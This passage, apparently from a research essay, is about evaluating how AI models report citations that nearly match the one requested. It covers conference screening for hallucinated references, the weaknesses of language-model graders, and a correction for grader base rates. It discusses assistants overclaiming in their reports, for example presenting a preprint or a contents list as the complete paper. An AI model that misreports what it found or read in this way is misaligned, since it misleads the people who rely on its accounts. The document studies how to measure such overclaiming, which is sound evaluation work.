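ICML excuses a swapped author list because it is a common error in reference files, but it counts invented co-authors. *Testing Our Foundations* likewise excludes incomplete references if the details given are correct and the work is identifiable. CiteAudit isn't entirely consistent. It lists leaving out a co-author as a type of hallucination, but it instructs its checker to accept shortened author lists.

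A test of near-match reports can avoid much of this argument. If a title has one wrong word, the assistant should name the real paper and point out the wrong word, whatever a conference would call the mistake.

### What happened when conferences screened papers

The organisers of ICLR (2026), another machine-learning conference, used an automated checker on their 19,525 submissions. It extracted the references and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The organisers reported that it had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated into English. These papers existed, but no index listed them under the translated titles.

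The organisers therefore treated each flag as something to investigate. Area chairs checked the flagged references, then the program chairs checked them all again, so at least three people reviewed every flagged paper. The conference rejected papers with confirmed hallucinated references and let authors appeal. The organisers haven't published how many flags were wrong, so nobody can compare their checker with those in HALLMARK.

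ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, found that more than 100 papers it had accepted cited nonexistent literature. There too, an automated system flagged the papers, and senior organisers confirmed each flag before the conference rejected them. The organisers later required these papers to go through the normal resubmission process.

These procedures suit an accusation against an author, where a false positive is harmful. An assistant answering one request has no panel of reviewers, but the person asking can review the results in a similar way if the assistant reports which databases it searched and what each returned.

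### Can a model grade hedged wording?

A near-match test with thousands of reports will probably need a language model to grade them, and the evidence on such graders is mixed at best. Fischer and colleagues mostly avoided the problem by detecting refusals with a fixed list of phrases and settling unclear cases by hand. That method works for separating refusals from answers, but not for checking whether "this is" was justified or whether "a reprint of" was the right relation.

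Models have particular trouble noticing when a source doesn't support a claim but doesn't contradict it either. *When Citations Mislead* (2026) tested them on claims about court decisions. One model, GLM-4.7, wrongly accepted 1.2 percent of the claims that a decision contradicted, but 9.6 percent of those that the decision didn't contain. When a model overclaims, the claim is usually unsupported rather than contradicted. For example, a contents list doesn't contradict the statement "this is the complete paper", but it doesn't support it.

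Graders also raise false alarms. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), only 45 to 51 percent of the claims an automatic verifier flagged were true hallucinations. Some of the rest were mismatches between document versions, which an assistant's grader would encounter constantly. Kim and colleagues had three models label 132 references. The majority label was correct for 97.5 percent of 80 known hallucinations, but for only 33 percent of 52 real papers that the benchmark had at first mislabelled.

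Grading instructions can also favour vagueness. In one prompt from *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a wrong but vague answer doesn't count as a hallucination unless it contradicts the reference answer or includes a specific false detail. This rule is reasonable for counting false statements, but as the only test of an assistant, it would pass reports like "I found an essay that may be related".

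None of these studies measured whether a model can distinguish a justified hedge from a needless one. Grading would be easier if the tester split it into small questions: which document did the assistant name, did it present that document as the one requested, what relation between the two did it state, and how much did it claim to have read? A program can then compare the answers with the known relation and the log. The tester should check the grader on pairs of reports that differ only in one phrase, such as "this is" and "the closest thing I found", and have people label a few hundred reports independently.

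Base rates affect the grader too. Suppose an assistant overclaims in 4 percent of reports, and the grader catches 90 percent of those but also flags 5 percent of the others. It will report an overclaiming rate of 8.4 percent, more than twice the true figure. If the tester knows the grader's error rates from the human labels, the correction is

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

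Here the correction gives (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.04, the right answer. It works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the new reports, so the tester should repeat the human check for each assistant.

### From verdicts to reports

CiteAudit and HALLMARK grade a program's verdict on a reference. The three labels used by Khajavi and colleagues come a little closer to testing near-match reporting, since 300 of their 982 physics references describe a real paper with a wrong detail. CiteResolve also requires the right source. But a program could score perfectly on all of these without telling a person that the paper it found is a preprint, or that it read only the abstract. No published benchmark seems to grade those statements across matched conditions.

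Developers could build a test largely from existing methods and data. Fischer and colleagues' method of removing papers from the library would work just as well if the tester left in a preprint or a review. HALLMARK's valid references could supply papers that have both a preprint and a conference version, and the tester could withhold one version. Reprints and translations would take more work because the indexes seldom record them.

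The reports are also worth testing on people. The tester could give participants a report on Newman's anthology and ask them for the page on which a quotation appears in *Mind*. Participants who understand the report will say that they need the journal. The share misled into giving the anthology's page number would measure the harm directly, without a grader having to interpret the hedges.
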